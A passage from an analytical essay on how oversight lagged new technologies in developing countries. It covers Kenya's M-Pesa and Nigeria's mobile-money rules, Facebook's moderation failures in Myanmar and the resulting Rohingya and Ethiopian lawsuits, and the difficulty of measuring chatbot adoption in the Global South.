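| Monthly returns on use | June 2007 | under 1 before | 2 before |
| Payments law passed | December 2011 | 4 | 2½ |
| Payments law in force | March 2014 | 6 | 5 |
| Fraud reports, liability and appeals binding on M-Pesa | February 2015 | 7 | 5½ |

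An observer who dated Kenya's oversight from the passing of the law would be more than two years early.

### How the central bank managed without a law

M-Pesa had a single operator, Safaricom, so the central bank had only one company to deal with. Safaricom's computers recorded every transfer, and customers' money sat in a bank that the central bank already licensed. The telecoms regulator, which did have legal power over Safaricom, deferred to the central bank on financial matters.

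Safaricom also had reason to cooperate, because its British parent, Vodafone, had invested heavily and feared for its reputation if criminals used the service. The M-Pesa team asked for approval before each expansion, such as salary payments and school fees. The central bank also had informal power over Safaricom's rival Zain, the second-largest operator. Zain applied in October 2008 to launch a service called Zap and was still waiting at the end of the year, although no payments law required it to wait.

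Regulators could be patient because the sums were small. The limit was 50,000 shillings per account per day, and the system that Kenyan banks used for large payments moved nearly 700 times as much money each day as M-Pesa. A collapse of M-Pesa would have been very hard on its customers but probably wouldn't have brought down the banks.

This sort of supervision has limits. A central bank can see from monthly totals how much money is moving, but not whether an agent in Kisumu is cheating his customers. Supervision also depends on the company. Gerald Nyaoma, the official responsible for M-Pesa, and his team worried about what would happen if other applicants lacked Safaricom's standing. The developer of a hosted AI model is in a similar position to Safaricom, though usually in another country, while an open-weight model has no operator for a regulator to call.

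### What Kenyans gained

M-Pesa's early benefit was a kind of insurance. When a household without access to it lost a job or a crop, its consumption fell by 7% on average. Consumption in households with access did not fall significantly, because relatives and friends sent them more money, and from further away.

Suri and Jack then studied whether M-Pesa reduced poverty in the long run. They compared households in 2014 by how many agents each had gained within a kilometre of home between 2008 and 2010, which ranged from none to several. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, since richer people signed up first. A household's chance of living on less than $1.25 per person a day was 0.7 percentage points lower for each extra agent.

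The figure of 194,000 households lifted out of extreme poverty comes from scaling up that estimate. The average household in the sample gained 4.7 agents, which at 0.7 points per agent implies a fall of about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack multiplied this by the number of Kenyan households, after excluding Nairobi, the far north and a further 17% to account for families they had lost touch with. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation and a lower bound, but it is a lower bound only if the 0.7 is right. The margin of error on that number alone gives a range of very roughly 90,000 to 300,000 households.

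The method works only if agents did not tend to open in places that were about to do better anyway. Suri and Jack argue that Safaricom had too many applications to pick promising areas, and that outside Nairobi it barely knew where applicants were. Data from before M-Pesa support their argument, since rural areas that later gained many agents had consumed no more in 2007 than other rural areas. That is decent evidence, but shopkeepers also choose where to open, and they may know things about a neighbourhood that a survey misses.

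The gains were concentrated in households headed by women, where going from no new agents to six was associated with 18.5% higher consumption per person. The researchers found no significant effect on consumption growth between 2008 and 2014 for households as a whole, but a clear one for households headed by women. The estimates also include the effects of bank agents and phone-based savings accounts, which followed M-Pesa's agents into the same places. Dean Karlan, an economist at Yale, told MIT News that the results were "provocative and enticing", which seems fair.

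### Fraud and debt

Evidence on harm is much thinner. The central bank's main early source was a survey it commissioned in September 2008 through Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, a development trust. This was almost certainly the first round of Jack and Suri's household survey, which had the same sponsor, date and size. More than 80% of users said they were happy with M-Pesa. Users often complained about agents without cash and occasionally reported attempted fraud. Such a survey could only pick up fraud that people had noticed and were willing to mention. It also came only eighteen months after launch, when fraudsters had had little time to learn the system.

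Jack and Suri cite evidence that some agents asked for unofficial cash fees, and reports that some talked customers into splitting one transaction into several, because the smaller transactions earned more commission in total. Agents had an incentive to keep the cash fees off the system, so the monthly returns would have missed them.

SIM-swap fraud is harder to prove. The criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, and can then try to take over the account. The 2014 regulations make the provider liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge, but the provider's contract may exclude that liability if it can show "at first glance" that the legitimate customer gave the instruction. After a successful SIM swap, the criminal's instruction looks like the customer's, so the burden of proof is likely to fall on the victim.

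Since 2014 the count of fraud has come from the providers' own monthly reports to the central bank. The regulations allow the central bank to publish statistics but don't require it to. The providers would also look bad if the numbers were high.

Debt became a risk with M-Shwari, a later partnership between M-Pesa and the Commercial Bank of Africa that let people open a bank account and request a loan by phone. The bank set each customer's loan limit from records of mobile money and airtime use. By April 2015 more than 10 million Kenyans had an account. Many had never had formal credit, and a loan that takes a minute to get is easy to take out unwisely. Being unable to repay a loan isn't fraud, so these cases wouldn't appear in the monthly reports unless the borrower complained.

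Suri and Jack measured consumption, savings, occupation and migration. A family that lost money to fraud or loan charges would have had less to spend, so some of these losses appear in the study as smaller gains. But readers can't tell from the study how many families lost money, or how much.

### Nigeria's rules

When Nigeria's central bank wrote its first rules for mobile payments in 2009, the country had four times as many phone lines as Kenya, and it also had Kenya's example to learn from. In January 2010 Nyaoma explained the Kenyan central bank's approach at a workshop in Lagos. The slides, Nyaoma (2010), *Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya*, show that 55% of Kenyans had a mobile phone in 2008 and 21% had a bank account.

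Unlike Kenya, Nigeria barred phone companies from running mobile money. They could only supply the network for services run by banks and other licensed companies, according to Afronomicslaw, a site on African economic law. The Central Bank of Nigeria (2015) kept the exclusion in its later framework, which made the lead bank in a bank-run service legally responsible to the central bank and to users. According to the International Bar Association's *Financial inclusion in Nigeria*, the regulator excluded phone companies to keep control of monetary policy, limit risk, and leave financial services to firms it had licensed.

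Almost a decade passed before the central bank changed course. In October 2018 it created the payment service bank licence, which subsidiaries of phone companies could apply for, as GSMA's *Payment Service Banks in Nigeria* (2022) describes. The first licences came only in 2020, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. That year a national survey found 38 million Nigerian adults without any financial services, almost as many people as lived in Kenya when M-Pesa took off.

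### Whether the rules should come first

Critics blame the Nigerian central bank's rules for the delay. TechCabal's *CBN regulations holding back mobile money revolution in Nigeria* compares Nigeria with Ghana, where mobile money started in 2009 under restrictive rules and grew slowly. In 2014 Ghana let phone companies run the service under the banking regulator's supervision, and a shop that doesn't take mobile money is now unusual there.

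Nigeria's population was about three and a half times Kenya's, so a proportional gain would have lifted about 700,000 households out of extreme poverty. This illustrative estimate is generous. Jack and Suri note that similar services in Tanzania and South Africa spread much less than Kenya's. Safaricom had nearly 80% of Kenya's phone customers, so most people's relatives were on the same network. Nigeria had several large rival networks, so mobile money might have spread more slowly there under any rules.

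Delay also makes people less safe, and no regulator records that harm. In 2006 more than half of the Kenyans who sent money within the country gave it to a friend or relative to carry, and about a quarter sent it with a bus company. The Ministry of Finance described travellers who deposited their cash in M-Pesa before a journey and withdrew it on arrival, to avoid being robbed on the way. Nigerians without access to such a service went on carrying cash.

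People who favor writing rules first can point to the protections that Kenyans lacked for seven years. They can also cite the finding that more than 60% of mobile money providers believe rules on identification, consumer protection and links between networks have supported their operations, according to Financial Nigeria's *Mobile money transaction value reaches $2 trillion* (2026). That figure is limited evidence, because only companies already in business could answer the question, which leaves out the phone companies that Nigeria shut out. A low total of mobile money fraud in Nigeria wouldn't prove much either, because people can't lose money through a service they don't use. It would be fairer to compare fraud per transaction in the two countries.

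The conditions in Kenya's 2007 letter and the trust account were modest rules set before M-Pesa had its first customer, and they don't seem to have slowed it. In Nigeria, the rule that slowed mobile money was the one on who could enter the market. Ghana's 2014 change supports this, because it kept the banking regulator in charge and let the phone companies in.

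## Facebook in Myanmar, and the court cases over Ethiopia

Kenya's central bank could supervise M-Pesa without a payments law because Safaricom was a Kenyan company that wanted the bank's goodwill. Facebook had no staff, offices or data in Myanmar, a country of about 53 million people, while it was becoming the main source of news there. In 2017 Myanmar's army carried out a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and about 700,000 of them fled the country. Posts calling for the deaths of Rohingya were easy to find on Facebook before, during and after the campaign. By late 2026, about twelve years after Facebook came into wide use in Myanmar, no court had ordered the company, now called Meta, to compensate any Rohingya.

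### From 500,000 internet users to 21 million

During Myanmar's decades of army rule, the state phone company charged $2,000 to $5,000 for a mobile phone, according to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom by country. The price fell to $200 in 2012, after a nominally civilian government took over. In 2013 state and army-owned companies sold a limited number of SIM cards by lottery for about $1.50 each. By the middle of that year the scheme was mired in corruption allegations, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013*.

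Competition expanded mobile access much more than the lottery did. Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar began selling service in 2014, and SIM cards became cheap for everyone. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the most detailed account of these years, reports that 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012 and that mobile subscriptions were equal to nearly half the population by 2016. Most buyers in Myanmar got a smartphone, while the first wave of buyers in Nigeria had phones that could only call and text.

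The smartphones usually came with Facebook already installed, and operators let customers use it without paying for data. The head of Telenor's local company told Reuters that the operators had started this themselves and that Facebook "should be sending flowers to me". BSR, a consultancy that Facebook paid to assess its effects in Myanmar, reported in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that some phone shops set up accounts for customers who never learned their passwords, and that a few shop owners used the passwords for extortion.

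*Facebooking in Myanmar* (Kyaw, 2019) reports 500,000 internet users in 2011, about 80% of them on Facebook, and 21 million in January 2019, all on Facebook. Reuters gives 7.3 million active Facebook users for 2015. If use had grown steadily between 2011 and 2015, Facebook would have passed 10% of the population in the second half of 2014. Most of the growth came after the new operators arrived, so the end of that year is a better guess. Facebook passed 30% in the first half of 2017, a few months before the army's campaign.

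These dates may be too early, because BSR heard that many people used between two and six accounts. If there were two accounts for every user, Facebook reached 10% of the population in early 2016 and had not reached 30% by 2019. Even on that assumption, Facebook passed the lower threshold for wide use before the campaign.

### One reviewer for a country

Facebook's rules already banned dehumanising speech about ethnic groups. To enforce them in Myanmar the company needed people who could read Burmese.

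| Date | Facebook users (millions) | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | no figure | 1 | |
| 2015 | 7.3 | about 4 | 1.8 million |
| January 2017 | 14 to 15.5 | no figure | |
| June 2018 | 18 | about 60 | 300,000 |
| Late 2018 | 21 | 99 | 210,000 |

The figures up to June 2018 come from Reuters, except for the number of users in January 2017, which is derived from BSR's growth rate. The figure of 99 comes from Facebook's reply to BSR (Facebook, 2018). Facebook had promised in its *Update on Myanmar* (2018) to have at least 100 by the end of the year. The figure for 2017 is missing, which is unfortunate because that year matters most. In WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*, a Facebook executive who was asked for a number would say only "dozens".

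Reviewers mostly worked through a queue of posts that users had reported. Some had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, and former reviewers told Reuters that they were trained to leave a post up if in doubt. Until 2015 the buttons for reporting a post were in English, which most people in Myanmar can't read. Software didn't help much either, because many phones in Myanmar used a local way of encoding Burmese letters that Facebook's systems had trouble processing. Reuters used Facebook's translation tool on a post calling for the killing of every Muslim in the country, and the English came out as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

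Facebook could have afforded more reviewers for Myanmar. The outsourced reviewers earned between $850 and $1,000 a month, so wages for 60 of them came to around $700,000 a year, not counting whatever the contractor, Accenture, charged on top. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. When the company did spend more on people and software, detection improved quickly. In the last quarter of 2017, its systems found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it, and two quarters later they found 52%. These percentages leave out hate speech that Facebook never removed, so they don't show how much remained.

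### The warnings

The earliest warning in Reuters' account came in November 2013, when Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying at Stanford, met Facebook's vice president of communications in California. Riots between Buddhists and Rohingya had killed at least 80 people the year before, and one nationalist group's Facebook page had a name that referred to beheading Muslims. The executive put Callan in touch with the company's project to bring the internet to poor countries and with an employee who dealt with charities. Callan says none of them could deal with the problem.

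Matt Schissler, an American doctoral student, gave Facebook examples of hate pages in calls and messages between March and December 2014, and the company removed one of the worst. Schissler and other activists also belonged to a private Facebook group with company staff, where they raised the case of an aid worker. Users had shared his photograph 229 times under a comment calling him a traitor to the nation, and Facebook had refused to remove the photograph. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph but not the comment above it.

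In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in the city of Mandalay. Myanmar's government also tried to reach Facebook, through Chris Tun, then a consultant at Deloitte. He failed at first, and the government briefly blocked the site. In later meetings Facebook promised that officials could email it reports of false news, but Tun found that the company couldn't handle Burmese and that his side had to translate every post into English.

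In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters on how people were misusing the platform. Facebook had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers that year, and took roughly three more years to reach 60. UN investigators also had little success when they used the ordinary reporting tool to report a post calling a human rights defender a "national traitor", which users shared more than 1,000 times.

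In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg promised American senators that Facebook would hire dozens more Burmese speakers. By then, the Rohingya refugees had been in Bangladesh for months. Shortly before, Zuckerberg had said that Facebook's systems caught a wave of inflammatory messages in September 2017. Six Myanmar groups replied that they had reported the messages themselves ("We believe your system, in this case, was us"), and Zuckerberg apologised.

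The UN's fact-finding mission published its report on 27 August 2018. Within hours Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 Pages and banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. According to Firstpost, it was the first time the company had banned a country's military or political leaders. Facebook must have prepared the removals before the report came out. They came four years and nine months after Callan's meeting and a year after the army's campaign began. A public accusation by the United Nations, reported around the world, finally led Facebook to act.

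Myanmar had no regulator that could have forced an earlier answer. The government published a draft law for an independent communications commission in May 2017 but never sent it to parliament. BSR reports that a senior official worried about finding enough qualified people to sit on the commission. The state had almost no capacity to protect users, although it did enforce laws on online speech, mostly against its critics. The 2013 telecoms law made online defamation punishable by up to three years in prison, and the authorities prosecuted at least 61 people for online speech in the year to May 2017.

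### Whether Facebook caused the violence

Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*. The mission was more careful in its written report to the UN Human Rights Council, where it called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to real violence. BSR, too, wrote that the link between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

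BSR's view carries less weight than the UN's, because Facebook paid for the work and BSR did no audit. It relied on documents, interviews with employees and conversations with about 60 people in Myanmar. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), on the legal blog Opinio Juris, called the result "anodyne". But BSR and the UN mission agree on this point.

There is strong evidence that the army used Facebook as a propaganda tool. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analyses what 43 Pages published from July to December 2017, during the campaign and the weeks before it. Facebook had removed 37 of them for hiding who ran them. In December 2018, it removed another 425 Pages that looked like independent news, entertainment or beauty sites but had links to the military (Facebook, 2018). In September 2017, while villages were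 still burning, the army chief posted that a race can only be swallowed "by another race". Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) describes how the UN mission used posts like this as evidence of genocidal intent.

Those posts are good evidence of what the commanders wanted, but they don't show whether Facebook caused the killing. Soldiers did most of it, under what the mission judged to be the effective control of a single command, and they could receive orders without Facebook. One person BSR interviewed said, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." The army had used scorched-earth tactics against minorities since the 1960s. Over the same decades, successive governments had pushed the Rohingya out of citizenship, and the courts had never held the army to account. In 2012, when only about one person in a hundred used the internet, violence in Rakhine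 State killed scores of people and drove 140,000 from their homes.

The record also overstates Facebook's share of the hatred. Reuters and researchers at Berkeley could collect more than 1,000 hateful posts because Facebook stores what people write. Nobody has a comparable archive of sermons, rumours in tea shops or speeches to soldiers. The African research on phone coverage has a similar bias, because violence near a phone mast was more likely to get into the data.

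Researchers have measured the effect of social media on violence more cleanly elsewhere. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with hostile posts about refugees, and rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. That link weakened during local internet and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain unless the posts contributed to the attacks. In Russia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared cities where the social network VK had spread more or less widely for reasons unrelated to politics. More social media led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong.

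The Russian finding suggests that Facebook had a real effect in Myanmar, where hostility to Muslims was old and widespread. But both studies concern crimes by civilians, alone or in small groups. The Mandalay riot of 2014 fits that pattern fairly well, and the civilians who joined the security forces in 2017 may fit it too. Facebook probably made mob violence more likely and the army's campaign more popular, but there is little reason to think that the army would have held back without it. Measuring the effect would require data on how many people saw which posts in each township. The UN mission asked for country data on hate speech and regretted that Facebook could not provide it.

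Facebook's failure to act is far easier to establish than how many people that failure harmed. Amnesty International concluded that the company consistently failed to enforce its own rules against anti-Rohingya content in the months and years before the 2017 atrocities, and Facebook has admitted that it was too slow to act. A court deciding a negligence claim would need evidence of both the failure and the harm it caused.

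### The Rohingya suit in the United States

Two Rohingya women sued Facebook in California, where it is based, about three years after BSR's assessment came out. Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit* reports that they filed anonymously and asked to represent other Rohingya refugees in a $150 billion class action. Their main claims were that Facebook had been negligent and that its service and recommendation algorithms were a defective product.

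The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had sued too late. The limit was two years, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026 for a different reason. The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

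The court applied a three-part test, which Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) set out. A company has immunity if it runs an online service, the plaintiff wants to treat it as the publisher or speaker of some content, and somebody else supplied that content. The parties disagreed about whether the women were treating Facebook as a publisher. The women argued that their objection was to the product's design, which pushed hateful posts at people who had not asked for them. The judges held that promoting or demoting other people's posts is part of publishing.

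The women also asked the court to apply foreign law instead of Section 230, but the court refused, according to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*. If it had agreed, victims abroad could have relied on their own countries' laws in US courts.

Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that the judges did not need to discuss the statute because they could have decided the case on the time limit. A ruling on the time limit would have affected only people who sued late, whereas a ruling on Section 230 also stands in the way of victims who sue promptly.

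The women then asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta was opposing that request in June 2026, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026). Both rulings ended the case before trial, so no jury has heard the evidence about Facebook and the violence.

With help from Victim Advocates International, other Rohingya refugees complained to the Irish office that handles breaches of the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, according to a timeline by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such an office can mediate but can't award damages.

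### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

A second attempt to establish liability concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion article critical of Meta, describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and alleged that he had links to the rebels. Users called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to hurry. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

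This chain of events is more direct than any that researchers have documented for the 2017 campaign in Myanmar. A specific accusation named Meareg, and people who could have read it killed him three weeks later. This still isn't proof that Facebook led to his death, since the killers may have known who he was without it, and a court would have to determine whether they did.

On 14 December 2022 his son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. His co-petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International who can't safely go home after similar posts, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified the hatred. Gathimba adds that Facebook chose softer measures over deleting inciting posts to protect its measure of user interaction. Almost a year before the war, a UN expert had urged social media companies to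 set up fast channels for reports from Ethiopian groups.

Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a company not registered in Kenya. It also argued that the dispute was about a contract and so belonged in an American court under Facebook's terms of service. If Meta had won that second argument, the plaintiffs would have had to overcome Section 230.

In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case. When Meareg filed, a contractor called Sama was reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi, and the court held that the review centre gave Kenyan judges jurisdiction. It also found the questions about fundamental rights serious enough for an enlarged bench. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the suit began.

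The ruling decided only where the case could go ahead. The parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026, nearly four years after the case was filed, to argue whether the petitioners could add new evidence. The truce in Tigray had collapsed by then.

### A harm in one country and a court in another

Ethiopian victims could sue in Nairobi because Meta's contractor, Sama, happened to review posts there. Facebook's Burmese reviewers worked in Manila, Dublin and Kuala Lumpur, not in Myanmar. So where a company puts its moderators partly determines which courts can hear its victims' claims. The Kenyan judges looked at where the review centre was when the case was filed, so Sama's departure didn't end the case. Someone harmed by a post today might need another link to Kenya.

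Kenya, which hosts the court, also has its own interest in attracting outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that its government has in effect taken Meta's side. Ethiopians can't vote in Kenya, and Rohingya refugees had no say over California's two-year time limit or a speech law that Congress wrote for American websites.

A foreign court may still be the only one available to victims. The UN mission examined eight inquiries that Myanmar's authorities had set up since 2012, found that none had led to a prosecution for gross abuses or to redress for victims, and concluded that justice was "not possible in Myanmar". A win in Nairobi could bring the plaintiffs compensation and might push Meta to change how it ranks posts across the region, but it would not give Ethiopia a regulator or a register of harms. The plaintiffs might also have to ask an American court to enforce the award.

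The first formal assessment of Facebook's effects in Myanmar came in November 2018, almost four years after its users passed 10% of the population and more than a year after they passed 30%. BSR describes it as a paid review of a product that 20 million people already used. The UN mission recommended that companies assess the effects on human rights before they enter a new market, The Verge (2018) reports. Myanmar-specific figures on the removal of hate speech also first appeared in 2018, and Facebook chose what to publish.

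Outsiders still do most of the recording. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* describes a year of monitoring, a decade after the campaigns against the Rohingya. The group took 232 Facebook posts containing hate speech that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. It checked whether Facebook removed them unprompted, then tried the company's reporting and appeals tools, and found that such speech persists on the platform. The liability gap has lasted about twelve years measured from the 10% threshold and nine from the 30% threshold, and it is still growing. People harmed by a chatbot whose company has no office in their country could also have to search for a court to hear their case.

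## Chatbot use in low- and middle-income countries, 2023 to 2026

Few governments count chatbot users, whereas Nigeria's regulator counted phone lines and Safaricom counted M-Pesa customers. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the number of users, and their estimates differ widely. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reports that 97.5% of Kenya's online adults use AI every month, but notes that another major report puts Kenya at 8.7%.

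The lower figure is almost certainly from Microsoft, whose estimate a year earlier was 7.8%. Its AI User Share measure covers 147 economies and now comes out every quarter, so it is the natural starting point for dating wide use. But it is based on the behaviour of people with Windows computers, which most Kenyans don't have.

### How Microsoft builds AI User Share

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method that they developed at Microsoft:

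1. Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless the owner opts out. From these data the researchers identify visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They drop people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month and calculate what share of the rest used AI.
2. They estimate how many people have a computer or tablet. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, to allow for other makes, and then by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the worst-equipped country gets 10% and any country near the top gets 100%.
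3. They multiply by the ratio of phone to computer web traffic in the country, which comes from the analytics company StatCounter. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average.
4. They add computer users to phone users and subtract an estimate of the people who are both.

In a hypothetical country with fewer computers per person than any other, if 30% of Windows users visit AI services and phones carry twice as much web traffic as computers, the method gives 3% of adults using AI on a computer and 6% on a phone. The total is 8.8% after subtracting the overlap. But the 3% depends on the 10% floor in the second step. If only 3% of adults there had a computer, the total would be 2.7%.

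Misra and colleagues added the floor because estimates for poorly equipped countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. They may be right, but this makes the estimates depend partly on the researchers' judgement in the countries with the least data.

Other steps probably push the estimate up too. The method assumes that if phones carry twice the web traffic of computers, they also have twice as many AI users, but someone with a computer in Lusaka is likely to be richer and better educated than a neighbour who has only a phone, and so more likely to use AI. The list of services includes Meta's chatbot site but not the assistant inside WhatsApp, which lowers the estimate, and the limit on the phone ratio lowers it for countries where nearly everyone goes online by phone. The researchers concede that their assumptions about phones are "difficult to validate", and neither Microsoft nor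 an outside reader can be sure which errors are larger.

Regional pooling is the biggest weakness of Microsoft's estimates for anyone studying countries with weak institutions. Where Microsoft had too little data, it combined neighbouring countries and gave them all the same number. It did this for 36 of the 147 economies, 29 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Nigeria's 8.7% for 2025 is a West African average shared with eleven neighbours, from Ghana to Niger. Ethiopia, Uganda and Somalia also share one figure, 6.4%.

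### The figures to mid-2026

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the first three rows below. The last row comes from the company's September 2026 report, as summarised in RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai news article. The Global South roughly means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

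| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has grown in percentage points but hardly changed in relative terms. The share of people using AI in the South was 57% of the Northern share at the start of the series and 56% at the end. The gap in points would also grow early on if the South were following the same S-curve as the North a few years later, so the table alone doesn't show that the South's lag in years is growing.

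The world average implies that about four fifths of working-age people live in the South, and hence that roughly two thirds of the world's AI users do. AI use in the South as a whole had already passed 10% by the first half of 2025.

Usage varies widely between countries, which averages for half the world don't show. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, more than twice Kenya's level. Laos, Vietnam, Cambodia and Iran were among the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between June 2025 and March 2026, each with at least 24% more users, though Microsoft warns that its Iranian data are limited.

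### Use among people who are online

The most striking result in the 2025 paper appears when the researchers divide AI User Share by the share of people who use the internet. A selection from their estimates, with the internet share that the division implies:

| Country | AI users, share of working-age people | AI users, share of those online | Implied share online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 12% | 34% | 34% |
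| Pakistan | 10% | 33% | 29% |
| Kenya | 8% | 22% | 36% |
| Rwanda | 6% | 17% | 35% |
| India | 14% | 20% | 71% |
| United States | 26% | 28% | 94% |
| Uganda (pooled) | 6% | 66% | 10% |

In the 15 economies with the least internet access among those with their own data, an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. Misra and colleagues conclude that demand already exists in these countries and that the main barrier is access.

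Online Zambians seem about as likely as online Americans to try a chatbot, which is surprising given the history of earlier technologies. This partly supports the claim that access is the main barrier to use, but the claim is too strong.

In a country where a third of people are online, those people are mostly educated, urban and young, the same groups that first bought mobile phones. The researchers acknowledge that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly. If the rest of Zambia got internet access and adopted AI at the same rate as current internet users, 34% of the country would use it. At a third of that rate among the newcomers, the national share would be about 19%.

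Microsoft's later figures are less favourable to the claim. In early 2026, 65.7% of people in the South and 90.1% in the North used the internet, which implies that about 23% of internet users in the South and 31% in the North used AI. If the South had the North's internet access and the same share of its internet users used AI, its overall AI share would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. That would close roughly half of the gap, and something other than access accounts for the rest.

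The division can also produce nonsensical figures, such as Uganda's 66%, which comes from dividing a regional average by a very low national internet figure. The researchers use Google searches for ChatGPT as a check. These support their result for Pakistan but not for Sri Lanka, where search interest is exceptionally high but the estimated share of people online who use AI is only 12%.

### Why Kenya comes out at both 8.7% and 97.5%

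The 97.5% is from a survey by the research company GWI. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* says GWI polled more than 240,000 people aged 16 and over, and that Kenya had the highest figure of 54 countries. The survey covers only internet users. If about 36% of Kenyans are online, as Microsoft's calculation implies, the result corresponds to about 35% of adults.

The survey also counts much more as AI use than Microsoft does, since Microsoft counts only visits to standalone AI products. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* explains that the survey includes the summaries at the top of Google searches and the processing inside programs such as Canva and Microsoft Office. Someone who looked up a football score could count as an AI user without knowing it.

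ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 42.1% of Kenyan internet users said they had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in any country and just ahead of the United Arab Emirates. That is about 15% of Kenyan adults, against Microsoft's 7.8% for all AI services together. The two sources therefore differ by a factor of about two when they cover similar use among the same people. People who answer surveys about the internet are probably keener users than most, and Microsoft probably misses people who use a chatbot only on a phone, so the true share is likely to be between the two figures.

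Web traffic data differ from Microsoft's estimates in the opposite direction, and by much more. Microsoft's figure of 28% for connected Americans is close to the World Bank's figure for ChatGPT use in high-income countries. But for connected people in Rwanda and the Gambia, Microsoft estimates 17% and 23%, about 25 to 30 times the World Bank's 0.7% for low-income countries. Use of other chatbots can't account for a difference that large. Traffic counts can miss people who use an app or share a connection, and Microsoft's floor and phone multiplier could make its estimates too high. Published estimates for the poorest countries therefore differ by more than a factor of ten, and nobody has done the household surveys that would settle the question.

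Traffic data can also be misleading for small countries. Misra and colleagues point out that an earlier World Bank ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can dominate the count in a small population.

Estimates of growth conflict too. We Are Social, a marketing agency that publishes yearly reports on internet use, estimates that the number of active generative AI users rose by more than 1.4 billion, or 141%, between April 2025 and April 2026. Microsoft's estimate of the share of people worldwide who use AI rose by about a quarter over roughly the same period. The two probably don't measure the same thing, and the 141% increase seems to come largely from a widening definition of use, as AI features appear in products that people already had.

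Microsoft's series is still the best available for estimating when a country passes a threshold, because its method stays much the same from one quarter to the next. If a country has its own estimate, it seems reasonable to allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction. A pooled estimate provides little information about any particular country.

### Free chatbots, WhatsApp and DeepSeek

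Chatbots have some of the advantages that helped Facebook spread in Myanmar. The main chatbots have free versions, and Meta has put its assistant inside WhatsApp, so WhatsApp users need no new app or account. In India, the phone companies Airtel and Jio began giving customers free access to paid chatbot plans in 2025, for a year or more. Such bundles matter most where people pay for data by the megabyte and few have a card that works for foreign subscriptions.

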